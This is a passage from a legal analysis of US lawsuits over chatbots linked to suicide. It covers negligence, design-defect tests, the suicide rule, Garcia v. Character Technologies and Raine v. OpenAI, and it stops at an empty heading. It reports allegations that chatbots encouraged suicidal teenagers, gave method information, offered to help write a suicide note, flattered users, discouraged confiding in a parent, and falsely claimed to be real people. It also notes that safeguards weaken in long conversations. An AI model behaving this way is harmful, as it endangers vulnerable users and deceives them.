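# Who is legally responsible when a chatbot is linked to self-harm: developers, deployers and users

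## Who can be held responsible, and on what legal grounds

Since 2024, families in the United States have been suing chatbot companies over the suicides and self-harm of people who had long conversations with the companies' chatbots. The defendants include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. State governments have followed, and *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the first state-led suit against OpenAI, which Florida's attorney general filed on June 1, 2026. The families generally allege that a chatbot deepened a crisis that a safer design would have interrupted, and the companies have contested their legal responsibility. Some legislatures have begun to write rules for chatbots, but the courts hearing these suits mostly apply tort law, the long-standing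 rules on when one party must pay another for harm, which judges developed in cases about trains, taxis and construction machinery.

### The chain from model to conversation

Suppose a firm trains a large language model, the software that generates a chatbot's replies. A second firm pays for access to the model and builds a storytelling app on it. A user of the app creates a character, say a gruff lighthouse keeper, by writing a paragraph about his past and how he speaks. Another user, who has never met any of the people involved, talks to the lighthouse keeper every night for three months.

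The first firm is the developer, and the second is the deployer, meaning the firm that offers a model to the public in an app or service. The other two are both users, one who wrote the lighthouse keeper character and one who talks to it. If the user who talks to it comes to harm, the other three will all have influenced the words on the screen, but none of them will have written those words. Their chances to prevent the harm also differ greatly. The character's author controls only one paragraph, while the developer chooses how the model responds to signs of distress and can test it before release. The deployer chooses the model, decides whether to check ages, and can probably see conversations that the developer cannot.

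The developer and deployer are often the same company. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also offers ChatGPT to the public, so a family that sues over ChatGPT need not work out in which role the company failed. Anthropic runs its own app for its chatbot, Claude, but also, as Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, licenses Claude to other companies that may build it into their products. When it licenses Claude, Anthropic looks more like a component supplier, a firm that supplies a part for another company's product. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after conversations on Character.AI, sued Google partly on the theory that it was a component supplier, and Rinkerman reports that the judge let that theory go forward.

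### Carelessness and defect

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or firm causes by failing to take reasonable care. In *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), the Washington Supreme Court said that a claimant must prove a duty, a breach of that duty, harm, and proximate causation between the breach and the harm. "Proximate" means that the breach was a cause in fact of the harm and was close enough to it for a court to impose liability. One of California's model jury instructions, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), requires the claimant to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The instruction omits duty because the judge decides whether one exists.

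Disputes over breach of duty are often about testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI moved up the release of its model GPT-4o to compete with Google. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they claim in their complaint that the new date "made proper safety testing impossible". OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. If a negligence claim reached a jury, the jurors would compare what OpenAI did before release with what a reasonably careful company would have done.

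Strict product liability is liability for harm from a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless. The claimant proves a defect and proves that the defect caused the injury. Some defects affect a single unit, such as the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, present in every unit. A third ground, failure to warn, covers dangers that the maker knew of or should have known of and kept from users. It might seem natural to compare one terrible reply from a chatbot with the exploding bottle. But each user of a given version talks to much the same model behind the same safeguards, and the families have mostly pleaded design defect and failure to warn. (All of this presupposes that a chatbot is a product, that its output is not protected speech, and that Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for content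 others provide, does not apply. The companies have room to dispute each point.)

In theory, negligence and strict liability differ considerably. The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978) that a manufacturer who took every reasonable precaution may escape liability in negligence but still be strictly liable if the jury concludes in hindsight that the design was unsafe. In practice, the difference may be smaller. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) quote a 1998 appeal decision in which the judges saw "no practical difference" between the two where liability depends on a design defect. Much of the same evidence is used for both. The remaining difference, which could be large for AI companies, is who has to prove what.

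### Two tests of a design, and one imagined safeguard

The California Supreme Court set out two tests of a design defect in the case of Ray Barker, who was hit by falling lumber after he jumped from a high-lift loader when its load seemed to tip. The loader had no seat belt or roll bar. A claimant needs to succeed on only one of the tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the benefits of the design do not outweigh its dangers.

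If a chatbot keeps talking however often a user shows signs of crisis, a claimant could argue that its design should have included a safeguard that, after repeated signs, ends the conversation and displays a helpline number.

Under the consumer expectations test, the judge first decides whether ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations about this kind of product and this kind of failure. Technical complexity does not settle the question, and the Judicial Council of California cites decisions in which courts accepted that a complex product may fail so plainly that its ordinary users would recognise the defect. The test also covers foreseeable misuse, so the company gains little by arguing that the user came for homework help and only later talked about despair. The standard is what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect, so the beliefs of the person who died do not decide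 the matter. If the test applies, the manufacturer may not use expert evidence about risks and benefits in its defence.

That last point makes the test attractive to families, but the test is a rather poor fit for the imagined safeguard of ending the conversation. Most people would probably expect a chatbot not to encourage someone who talks of suicide. It is less clear that they would expect it to stop replying, since many would expect a friend to keep talking. Under this test, a claimant would do better to complain about what the chatbot wrote than about its failure to end the conversation.

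The risk-benefit test suits the safeguard better. The court in *Barker* named five factors for the jury:

- how grave the danger is;
- how likely it is;
- whether a safer alternative design is feasible;
- what the alternative would cost;
- what harm the alternative would itself do to the product and to consumers.

The potential harm is death, which is very unlikely in any one conversation, but a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot rely much on that. It looks easy to show that safeguards are feasible, because Anthropic has already given some Claude models the ability to end conversations. It also runs a suicide and self-harm classifier, a small AI model that scans active chats for signs that someone may need help. The company's best defence is therefore unlikely to be that safeguards cost too much.

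The real disagreement between the two sides would be over the fifth factor. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. When a classifier on Claude.ai detects such a risk, a banner points the user to a helpline or a trained professional. The Raines, by contrast, want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when a user raises methods of self-harm, the Los Angeles Times reported. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, list ending self-harm conversations and stronger crisis escalation as feasible safer designs, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a summary of their suit by the law firm McGuireWoods.

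The same argument came up in Barker's trial. Defence experts testified that a seat belt would have made the loader more dangerous because an operator might need to get out fast. A chatbot company could argue that ending a conversation may leave a person with nobody at the worst moment, or may lead them to open a new chat, where the count of warning signs restarts from zero. Whether that happens more often than the safeguard helps is an empirical question, and the answer isn't obvious.

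Under *Barker*, once the claimant shows that the design proximately caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put this burden on the defendant because the cost and feasibility of alternatives are technical matters that the manufacturer knows best. A company that had compared several responses to a crisis could show the jury its results. It might have tested ending the chat, showing a banner, or alerting someone the user had nominated, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature has allowed for adults since May 2026. Without such comparisons, the company would have to rely on intuition to meet its burden. This gives companies a legal reason to test, although unfavourable results would also be evidence in a negligence case of what the company knew.

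### Why suicide is a hard case

A claimant who proves carelessness or a defect must also prove that it caused the death. For well over a century, American courts mostly refused to find causation when the death was a suicide. They treated the suicide as a superseding cause, a later event so independent of the original wrong that it relieves the wrongdoer of liability.

The classic decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* of 1881. A train collision in December 1874 injured a passenger, Charles Scheffer, who died by suicide eight months after the collision. His executors said the injuries had caused phantasms and forebodings that eventually overcame his reason. The court ruled for the railroad, holding that Scheffer's own act was the proximate cause of his death and that nobody at the railroad could have foreseen either the suicide or the insanity before it. The court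 combined these two reasons, but they are separate, and the second is much weaker against a company whose product has received repeated messages about suicidal thoughts.

In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal held that a defendant who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it, even if the person knew what he was doing and the defendant did not foresee the death. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and humiliated him in front of friends and business associates until he took his own life. English common law had treated suicide as a felony and taken the dead person's goods from the family. The court suspected that this view was an unstated reason for older American decisions against liability, and it felt free to reconsider the question because suicide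 was not a crime in California.

The same court kept a narrower exception for mere negligence. The defendant is liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. If the person could still have decided against suicide, the suicide breaks the chain of causation. The judges also cited decisions based on a special relationship or custody. Under those decisions, a hospital or asylum that takes charge of a patient at risk must guard against that risk, and the patient's own act does not excuse its failure to do so.

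None of these exceptions was made for software, and some fit chatbot cases better than others. No chatbot company has custody of anyone, so a claimant would have to persuade a court that months of intimate conversation create a comparable duty. It is hard to attribute an intention to cause distress to a company that wants satisfied customers, though Shamblin's parents do allege deliberate encouragement of suicide. According to McGuireWoods' summary, they also allege that ChatGPT's design led their son into isolation, psychological dependency and severe depression. That allegation is closer to the exception for a mental state the defendant caused, but depression alone would not satisfy *Tate*; the illness must have left him unable to refrain from suicide. OpenAI has responded publicly to such suits by saying that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress and guide people toward real-world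 support.

The more promising route for families is foreseeability, which the judges in *Tate* expressly left open for cases of voluntary suicide. The Washington Supreme Court considered foreseeability in *Scott*. Four people aged 17 to 27 had died by suicide after buying the same kind of product on Amazon's website. A lower appeal court threw out the families' claims, relying on a 1930 decision about a man injured by a taxi. In February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that suicide is not a superseding cause as a matter of law and left the fact finder to decide whether these deaths were within the foreseeable range of harm. The families had alleged that Amazon knew of the danger from bereaved parents and a letter from Congress. The justices compared this alleged knowledge with a 1971 case in which a hospital had known of a patient's suicide risk before its careless act.

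Lawyers at Reed Smith, writing from the defence side, called the decision "palpably wrong" and pointed out that the product has legitimate uses. Chatbots also have legitimate uses, but a chatbot company may hold far more information about the particular person than Amazon had about its buyers. Shamblin's parents allege this about OpenAI.

The law has moved further in some states than in others. Long (2019), in *Abolishing the Suicide Rule*, found that courts in negligence cases were still generally reluctant to impose liability, with a slight trend away from that position. Nevada's highest court has since dropped the rule for all suicide cases, according to a tort law blog post, *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025). South Carolina's highest court has denied that any such general rule exists there. According to *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag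 Cause A Suicide?*, the judge first considers whether the suicide was unforeseeable as a matter of law, and if it was not, the question goes to the jury. Many other states keep the rule, so the same chatbot conversation could support a claim in one state but not in another.

A claim can also fail because the claimant cannot prove foreseeability. In *Cotten v. Wilson* (2019), the estate of a woman who died by suicide while staying in the defendant's home argued that he should have known she was at risk. The Tennessee Supreme Court rejected the claim because it found too little evidence that her death was a reasonably foreseeable probability.

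### Whose claim it is, and what an early ruling decides

When someone dies, two kinds of claim usually follow. A wrongful-death claim belongs to the surviving relatives and covers their own losses. Tate's widow and children, for example, asked for $496,000 for the loss of his society, comfort, protection and support, and for $25,000 in punitive damages on top. A survival claim is the one the dead person could have brought if he had lived, and his estate or successors carry it on. Adam Raine's parents sue in both capacities: in their *First Amended Complaint* they appear "individually and as successors-in-interest" to their son. (Either way, a company may argue that the user's own conduct should reduce or defeat the award.)

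The suit begins with a complaint setting out the claimant's allegations. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which Californian courts call a demurrer, arguing that the alleged facts give no legal claim. The judge hears no witnesses and assumes that the allegations are true. Washington's standard is especially forgiving to claimants, as its Supreme Court allowed dismissal only if no facts at all could justify recovery. Federal judges require somewhat more, because the alleged facts must make the claim plausible. A successful motion may end the case for good, as it did for Scheffer's executors. If the motion fails, the case merely continues, and the defendant can still raise defences, as Amazon can with misuse and others.

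Discovery comes next, and each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. An AI company may have to hand over internal safety tests and staff messages about a release date. The defendant may then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence is too thin for any reasonable jury to find against it. The claim in *Cotten* failed at this stage. Few cases reach trial, and even a verdict may be overturned on appeal. In *Barker*, the jury sided with the manufacturer by ten votes to two, but the appeal judges reversed because the trial judge had explained "defect" wrongly.

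The parties can also settle at any point, which leaves the legal questions undecided. In January 2026, the two sides in *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, a Colorado suit over a daughter's death, told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. The most discussed ruling in this field, Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, denied a motion to dismiss in part. As Rinkerman cautions, such a ruling does not establish that the alleged facts are true or that the claims will succeed.

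## Garcia v. Character Technologies: is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide on February 28, 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a federal court in Florida that October. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that her wrongful-death suit was the first in the United States against an AI company over a child's suicide. Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss on May 21, 2025, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). The order recounts Garcia's allegations, which the judge had to take as true at that stage.

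According to Garcia, her son talked with many characters, including one presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly with imitations of figures from *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations were romantic and sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist who, unaware of the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In his last exchange with one character, he raised the idea of coming home to her, and the chatbot welcomed the idea. Garcia regards that reply as encouragement to die. In a statement carried by MTSU's Free Speech Center, Character Technologies said it cares "deeply about the safety of our users".

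Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google and Google's parent Alphabet, though she later agreed to drop Alphabet. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, bars all her claims and that Character.AI is not a product. Conway's ruling never mentions Section 230, an obvious defence, so she neither accepted nor rejected it, although accounts of the ruling disagree about whether she dealt with it.

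### When an app counts as a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the company argued that it provides a service. Florida took its rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The Restatement lists examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Courts have mostly refused to extend the rule to words and ideas. Conway cited a mother's failed suit over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab her son, and another over the literature of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons.

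Conway relied instead on decisions that separate an idea from the thing that delivers it. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned how it worked rather than any idea in it. Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaints. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. The design complaints, in her view, were the missing age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent material. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

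The precedents for this are thinner than they look. *Brookes* is a trial-court decision. Conway also cited a report on the dating app Grindr, but no judge had adopted that report when the parties ended their case. The facts differ too. Lyft's app would have been just as distracting whatever words were on the screen, whereas Sewell's alleged injury came through the words. Conway bridged the gap by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That proves rather too much, since no conversation on any app is possible without the app's design. At trial, Garcia would have had to show that some particular missing feature would have changed what happened. (The families suing OpenAI in California face the same dispute over products and services.)

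### Whether the output is speech

If the First Amendment barred every claim, it would hardly matter whether the app was a product. Character Technologies pointed out that courts have long rejected suits over songs, films and games that allegedly led to suicide or violence. Courthouse News reported that the company's examples included suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and Dungeons & Dragons. The company argued that "the medium makes no difference".

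The company relied more on its users' right to receive speech than on its own right to speak. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suspects that this was tactical, because a company that avoids calling itself the publisher of a chatbot's words can still deny that role if someone sues it for defamation.

Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. Businesses can sometimes assert their customers' rights, and the Supreme Court once let a beer seller do so to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But the users' right helps the company only if a chatbot's output is speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it is "at this stage".

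The defendants had compared Character.AI's characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. Conway took this reasoning to mean that speech must express something, and she wanted to know how Character.AI's output was similar. She then turned to a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out their own choice to exclude a message. If they instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine which those are, it is less clear that any human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example.

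She therefore left the question open. Courthouse News reported her as saying that the company's language models "are not speech", which is much stronger than anything she wrote.

The critics thought it was a mistake even to leave the speech question open. Goldman argued that words strung together are speech by definition and that the only real question is who is speaking. He also objected that Barrett's musings about AI are not law, because she wrote only for herself. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) read Conway's answer as a possible no, which it called "certainly unfortunate". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) argued that the expression comes from people, because developers make expressive choices when they train and fine-tune a model, and users add their own when they steer it towards what they want to read. The digital-rights group EFF warned that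 the government could ban chatbots that criticise it if their output had no protection.

According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia replied that the First Amendment protects speech, not predictive text. Even if the output were speech, she argued, the Constitution would not protect output this harmful. TLPC (2025), a University of Colorado law clinic, supported her by pointing out that copyright law does not protect material without a human author. It argued that text produced by statistical methods, with no human intent behind it, should not count as speech either, and that a judge could not settle the matter before the parties had gathered evidence.

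The critics seem right on the narrow question of whether chatbot output is speech. A chatbot's explanation of a new tax conveys ideas to its reader, and a ban on unfavourable explanations would be a free-speech problem whoever the speaker was. But that does not mean Garcia had to lose. FIRE accepts that some categories of speech are unprotected, and it mentions people who have sued AI developers for defamation. Those suits rest on the premise that speech can lead to liability. The company's precedents also differ from her case because Osbourne recorded the same song for everyone, while Character.AI generates each reply for one person, partly from what that person has just written. The precedents do not settle whether this difference matters constitutionally, and a court could decide that it does not.

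Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE supported the request because early rulings about a new technology tend to last. Courts, for example, still read Section 230 largely as one appeal court did in 1997. Conway refused in July 2025. She said the case would go forward even if the appeal judges reversed her, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

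### Age checks, human manner and one harmful sentence

Goldman calls the line between design and content "illusory". He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that designing an app is itself a form of expression. One way to test this is to ask whether a claimant could describe a defect and how to repair it without reading any conversation.

An engineer could establish that the app did not verify ages, and could add verification, without knowing what any character had written. Goldman objects on constitutional grounds, writing that the government may not require age checks online, so an app without them cannot be defective. His premise no longer holds without exception, because in June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on many pornographic websites, though that decision did not concern chatbots.

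The harder problem for Garcia would have been causation. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over, and Sewell was 14, so even a perfect age check that enforced the rating would have let him in. To help him, the check would have had to trigger something else, such as a ban on minors (the company ended open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025) or a tamer version for teenagers. A ban is a design decision, but a tamer version also involves content, because somebody has to decide what the characters may say to a 14-year-old.

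The characters' human-like manner consists of several features. The app shows moving dots while a reply is on its way, as messaging apps do, and this is plainly design. Characters also stammer and write "Uhm", which is style, and a novelist would call style expression. Garcia alleged that many characters also insist they are real people. Each such statement has a meaning and is false, but a tendency to repeat the claim across conversations is a property of the whole system, which the developer can measure and reduce. Conway counted the mannerisms as design. The decision is defensible for tendencies of this kind because they are present in every unit. Still, somebody has to read the replies to find the tendency, which gives Goldman's argument some support.

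The reply in Sewell's last exchange counts as content, since Conway put the characters' remarks about suicide in that category. It would also be hard to call the reply a defect on its own, because a character's invitation to come home is ordinary romantic dialogue. Sewell's earlier messages made it dangerous. Garcia could argue that the app lacked a safeguard that would have recognised the danger in those messages and stopped the role-play, and the reply would then be evidence for that claim. A publisher can cut a dangerous sentence from a book, but a chatbot's developer doesn't choose the individual sentences and can only make dangerous ones less likely. Nearly every complaint about a chatbot's words can therefore become a complaint about its design.

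This makes the line usable but awkward for families, because the features that most clearly count as design are hard to connect to a death. The chatbot's words have the most direct connection to it, but they are also the least clearly part of a product. California's consumer-expectations test instead favours complaints about what a chatbot wrote. A claimant facing both rules would probably do best to argue that the chatbot tended to write harmful messages, and to cite the worst ones as evidence.

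### The remaining claims

A negligence claim requires a duty, whether or not the app is a product. Florida law generally imposes no duty to prevent a suicide unless the defendant has taken custody of the person. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell. She argued that the company's control over an app aimed at minors should be enough, and Conway noted that she cited no authority for this.

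Conway instead based the duty on a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce that risk if they can control it. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew of the risks before they released the app, and Conway found this sufficient. A Florida claimant may therefore not need to compare a chatbot company to a hospital. Conway did not discuss whether suicide is a superseding cause, so the company could have returned to that argument later.

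She dealt with the other claims more briefly.

| Claim | Main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence per se (carelessness shown by breaking a statute, here one against simulating sexual activity online before a child under 16) | Garcia described no simulated sexual activity | Survived, because both sides had offered only bare assertions |
| Failure to warn | Garcia did not claim that she monitored her son's technology or usually read warnings | Survived, because she alleged that she would have kept him off the app had she known the dangers |
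| Deceptive and unfair practices | No deception harmed Sewell | Survived, because she alleged that he believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit) | Sewell received the app's features in return for his fees and data | Survived, because it was too early to call that exchange adequate |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous, nor aimed at Garcia | Dismissed, with no chance to amend |

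Several of these claims survived despite weak support. On failure to warn, Goldman asked how a warning in the app would have reached a mother who did not use it. He also doubted that a text conversation can count as simulated sexual activity under the statute. The deception claim also had a gap, since Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held real licences.

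Conway dismissed the claim for intentionally caused distress, the one closest to the Californian decision in *Tate*. She wrote that in Florida such a claim typically requires offensive physical contact, which a chatbot cannot make. She also found that any outrageous conduct was directed at Sewell and that his mother was not present to witness it. If other Florida judges agree, families there will have to rely mainly on claims of negligence and product defects.

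### Google as a component supplier

Google said that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia's answer was that it had supplied a component. Under the rule that Conway applied, a component supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- the component was itself defective and caused the harm;
- the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

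A firm that sells sound bolts is therefore not liable merely because a customer uses them in a badly designed machine.

Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google", where Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on the conversational model LaMDA. Conway said this allegation would fail if it meant only that the startup had used similar technology, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. On integration, Google had provided cloud services since May 2023, including specialised chips without which, according to Garcia, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". The alleged defect was the model's human-like character. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed.

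The weak point is integration. Conway herself cited a decision in which a company had designed car seats with the manufacturer Saturn, and the judge found that joint design alone was not substantial participation in integrating the seats into the cars. Renting out chips, even on terms that suit the customer, looks like less involvement in the design than that.

The facts were also in dispute. In a sworn declaration, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, Shazeer said the startup had built a new model from his published research, without Google's proprietary code, data or trade secrets. He also said that most of its computing power came from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023. He had an interest in the outcome, and no jury weighed his account. If his account is accurate, Google contributed published research and, later, computing power, and the component claim would probably have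 failed under Conway's reasoning.

The rule only partly fits a company that clearly does supply a model, by selling other firms access to it. A brake can be defective by itself because everyone knows what it is for, but a general-purpose language model has no such fixed use. The ability to stay in character is valuable in a tool for novelists and may be dangerous in a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers, so whether it is a defect depends largely on the deployer's product. The claimant then has to prove that the supplier substantially participated in designing that product, but a supplier that sells every firm the same access has hardly participated in any firm's design.

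Some behaviour, though, would be dangerous in nearly any product. A model that encourages suicidal users to harm themselves is unsafe in a homework app as well as in a companion app, and a claimant could reasonably call that a defect in the component itself. A model also determines far more of the finished product's behaviour than a bolt does. Even the characters that users wrote on Character.AI relied, in Garcia's account, mainly on the company's programming and training data. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can also correct it after the sale, unlike the maker of a bolt.

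In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project described the core issue as whether the language model is a defective product. Conway's ruling was about the app. She treated the model as a component without considering whether a model sold by itself is a product, a question that a future supplier will raise.

Goldman feared that the decision could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other firms build with its model, and that developers would respond by no longer sharing their models. That goes beyond what Conway decided, since a claimant must still prove a defective component or substantial participation. But if supplying computing power counts as participation, the threshold is low and his concern is reasonable. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John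 McGinnis, who objects to any strict liability for AI because it may discourage systems that do more good than harm. His objection does not apply to Garcia's negligence claim, which required her to prove carelessness.

### What Google knew, and who controlled the startup

Garcia's second theory against Google was that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She had to show that Google substantially assisted the wrongdoing and actually knew about it, since carelessly failing to notice it would not be enough.

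Conway based the knowledge element on allegations about Google's own research into LaMDA. Google had refused to release that model to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Conway thought these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew the startup was distributing a defective product. She again pointed to the cloud services for the assistance element. The Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for aiding terrorists who used the same service as everyone else, but Google's services were available only to sophisticated customers and catered to the startup's needs.

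The inference about knowledge seems generous, because a company could know in 2021 that a kind of model carries risks without knowing that a particular app, launched by another company a year later, is defective. Goldman added that either company might have dealt with the early concerns in the meantime, and that Conway could not consider evidence of this on a motion to dismiss.

The founders argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that it had none under the ordinary rules, but argued that Character Technologies was their alter ego, meaning that they had dominated the company and misused its corporate form so thoroughly that the court should disregard the legal separation between them and the company. Conway allowed 90 days to gather evidence on the alter ego claim.

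Shazeer renewed his objection in August 2025. In his declaration, he said the company had a board that met regularly, had raised about $150 million from outside investors in March 2023, and had about 150 employees when he left. Garcia's lawyers answered that he had been its sole director and majority shareholder, although he described himself as a minority shareholder after the 2023 investment. They alleged that he had founded the company to escape Google's safety rules, and quoted him saying on a podcast that the plan was to "launch as fast as we can". His lawyers replied that, even if true, founding a company to avoid another company's safety rules is not a misuse of the corporate form.

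In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehired both founders. If the alter-ego theory failed and the court had no other basis for jurisdiction, Garcia could not pursue the founders personally in Florida, whatever they had earned from the company.

### The settlement of January 2026

These questions never went to trial. Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google, according to a January 7, 2026 court filing reported by Clare Duffy for CNN. The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026) quotes the filing as describing "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims". The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve them, according to the Associated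 Press (2026).

As a result, no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective or caused Sewell's death. No appeal court reviewed Conway's distinction between design and content or her reluctance to treat output as speech. Other judges may follow her reasoning, but a federal trial judge's decision does not bind them. Some of the evidence may never become public. Garcia told the senators that her lawyers had read her son's final messages but she could not, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. Her lawyers had cited one of those messages as their most significant evidence of causation.

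The settlement also left Google's responsibility as a supplier unresolved, and that question has since become more important. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported in October that Character.AI was bankrupt. A family that sues the company now may find it judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money or insurance to pay damages. The family would then have a strong reason to pursue the companies that supplied the technology.

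## Raine v. OpenAI: how the user's own conduct affects the company's liability

The suit over Adam Raine's death involves no separate supplier like Google, so the argument is about the user's responsibility instead. OpenAI attributes the death partly to Adam's own conduct and partly to other people's failure to help him.

### What his parents allege

Adam Raine was 16 and lived with his family in California. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) describes him as a basketball player and avid reader who was considering a medical career. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. According to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*, he was telling it about his distress by late autumn, and in December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. His use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours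 a day in March. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a suicide note. They blame several design choices. GPT-4o's memory feature, on by default, stored personal details between conversations. Its replies expressed empathy in the first person, flattered him and kept offering to continue the conversation.

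The Raines particularly emphasize OpenAI's written rules for the model. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. Under the new rules, the model was to encourage distressed users to seek support and to offer crisis resources, but it "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. The Raines point out that ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted text.

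The passage the Raines quote from the 2022 rule covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide they describe, since a teenager's message that life feels meaningless does none of those things. The February 2025 version still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so some of the alleged replies may have broken OpenAI's rules. A product that departs from its maker's rules can still have a design defect, but this reading weakens the claim that OpenAI chose the outcome.

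The complaint also relies on OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week in April. By the Raines' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16, yet the Raines say no safeguard ever ended a conversation or notified his parents.

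These numbers are probably the strongest part of the complaint, but more than half of the flags (196) had a confidence of 50% or less, and cutting off every such conversation would presumably interrupt many people who were in no danger. The last image Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0%. The Raines treat that score as a failure, but OpenAI could cite it as evidence that its software did not detect the danger at that point. The rise in flags over four months is harder for the company to explain. The Raines do not allege that any employee read the messages, so a court may have to decide whether a score in a database counts as something OpenAI knew.

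By the time the Raines amended their complaint on October 22, 2025, they could use OpenAI's own publications against it. On the day they first sued, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Its report on a later model, GPT-5, also included results for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but scored 73.5% in conversations with several turns, which is how someone who spends hours a day with ChatGPT uses it. The second test may also have been harder in other ways.

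In their amended complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately changed its rules to keep users engaged. If they proved that the company consciously disregarded users' safety, they could seek punitive damages as well as compensation.

### What OpenAI answered

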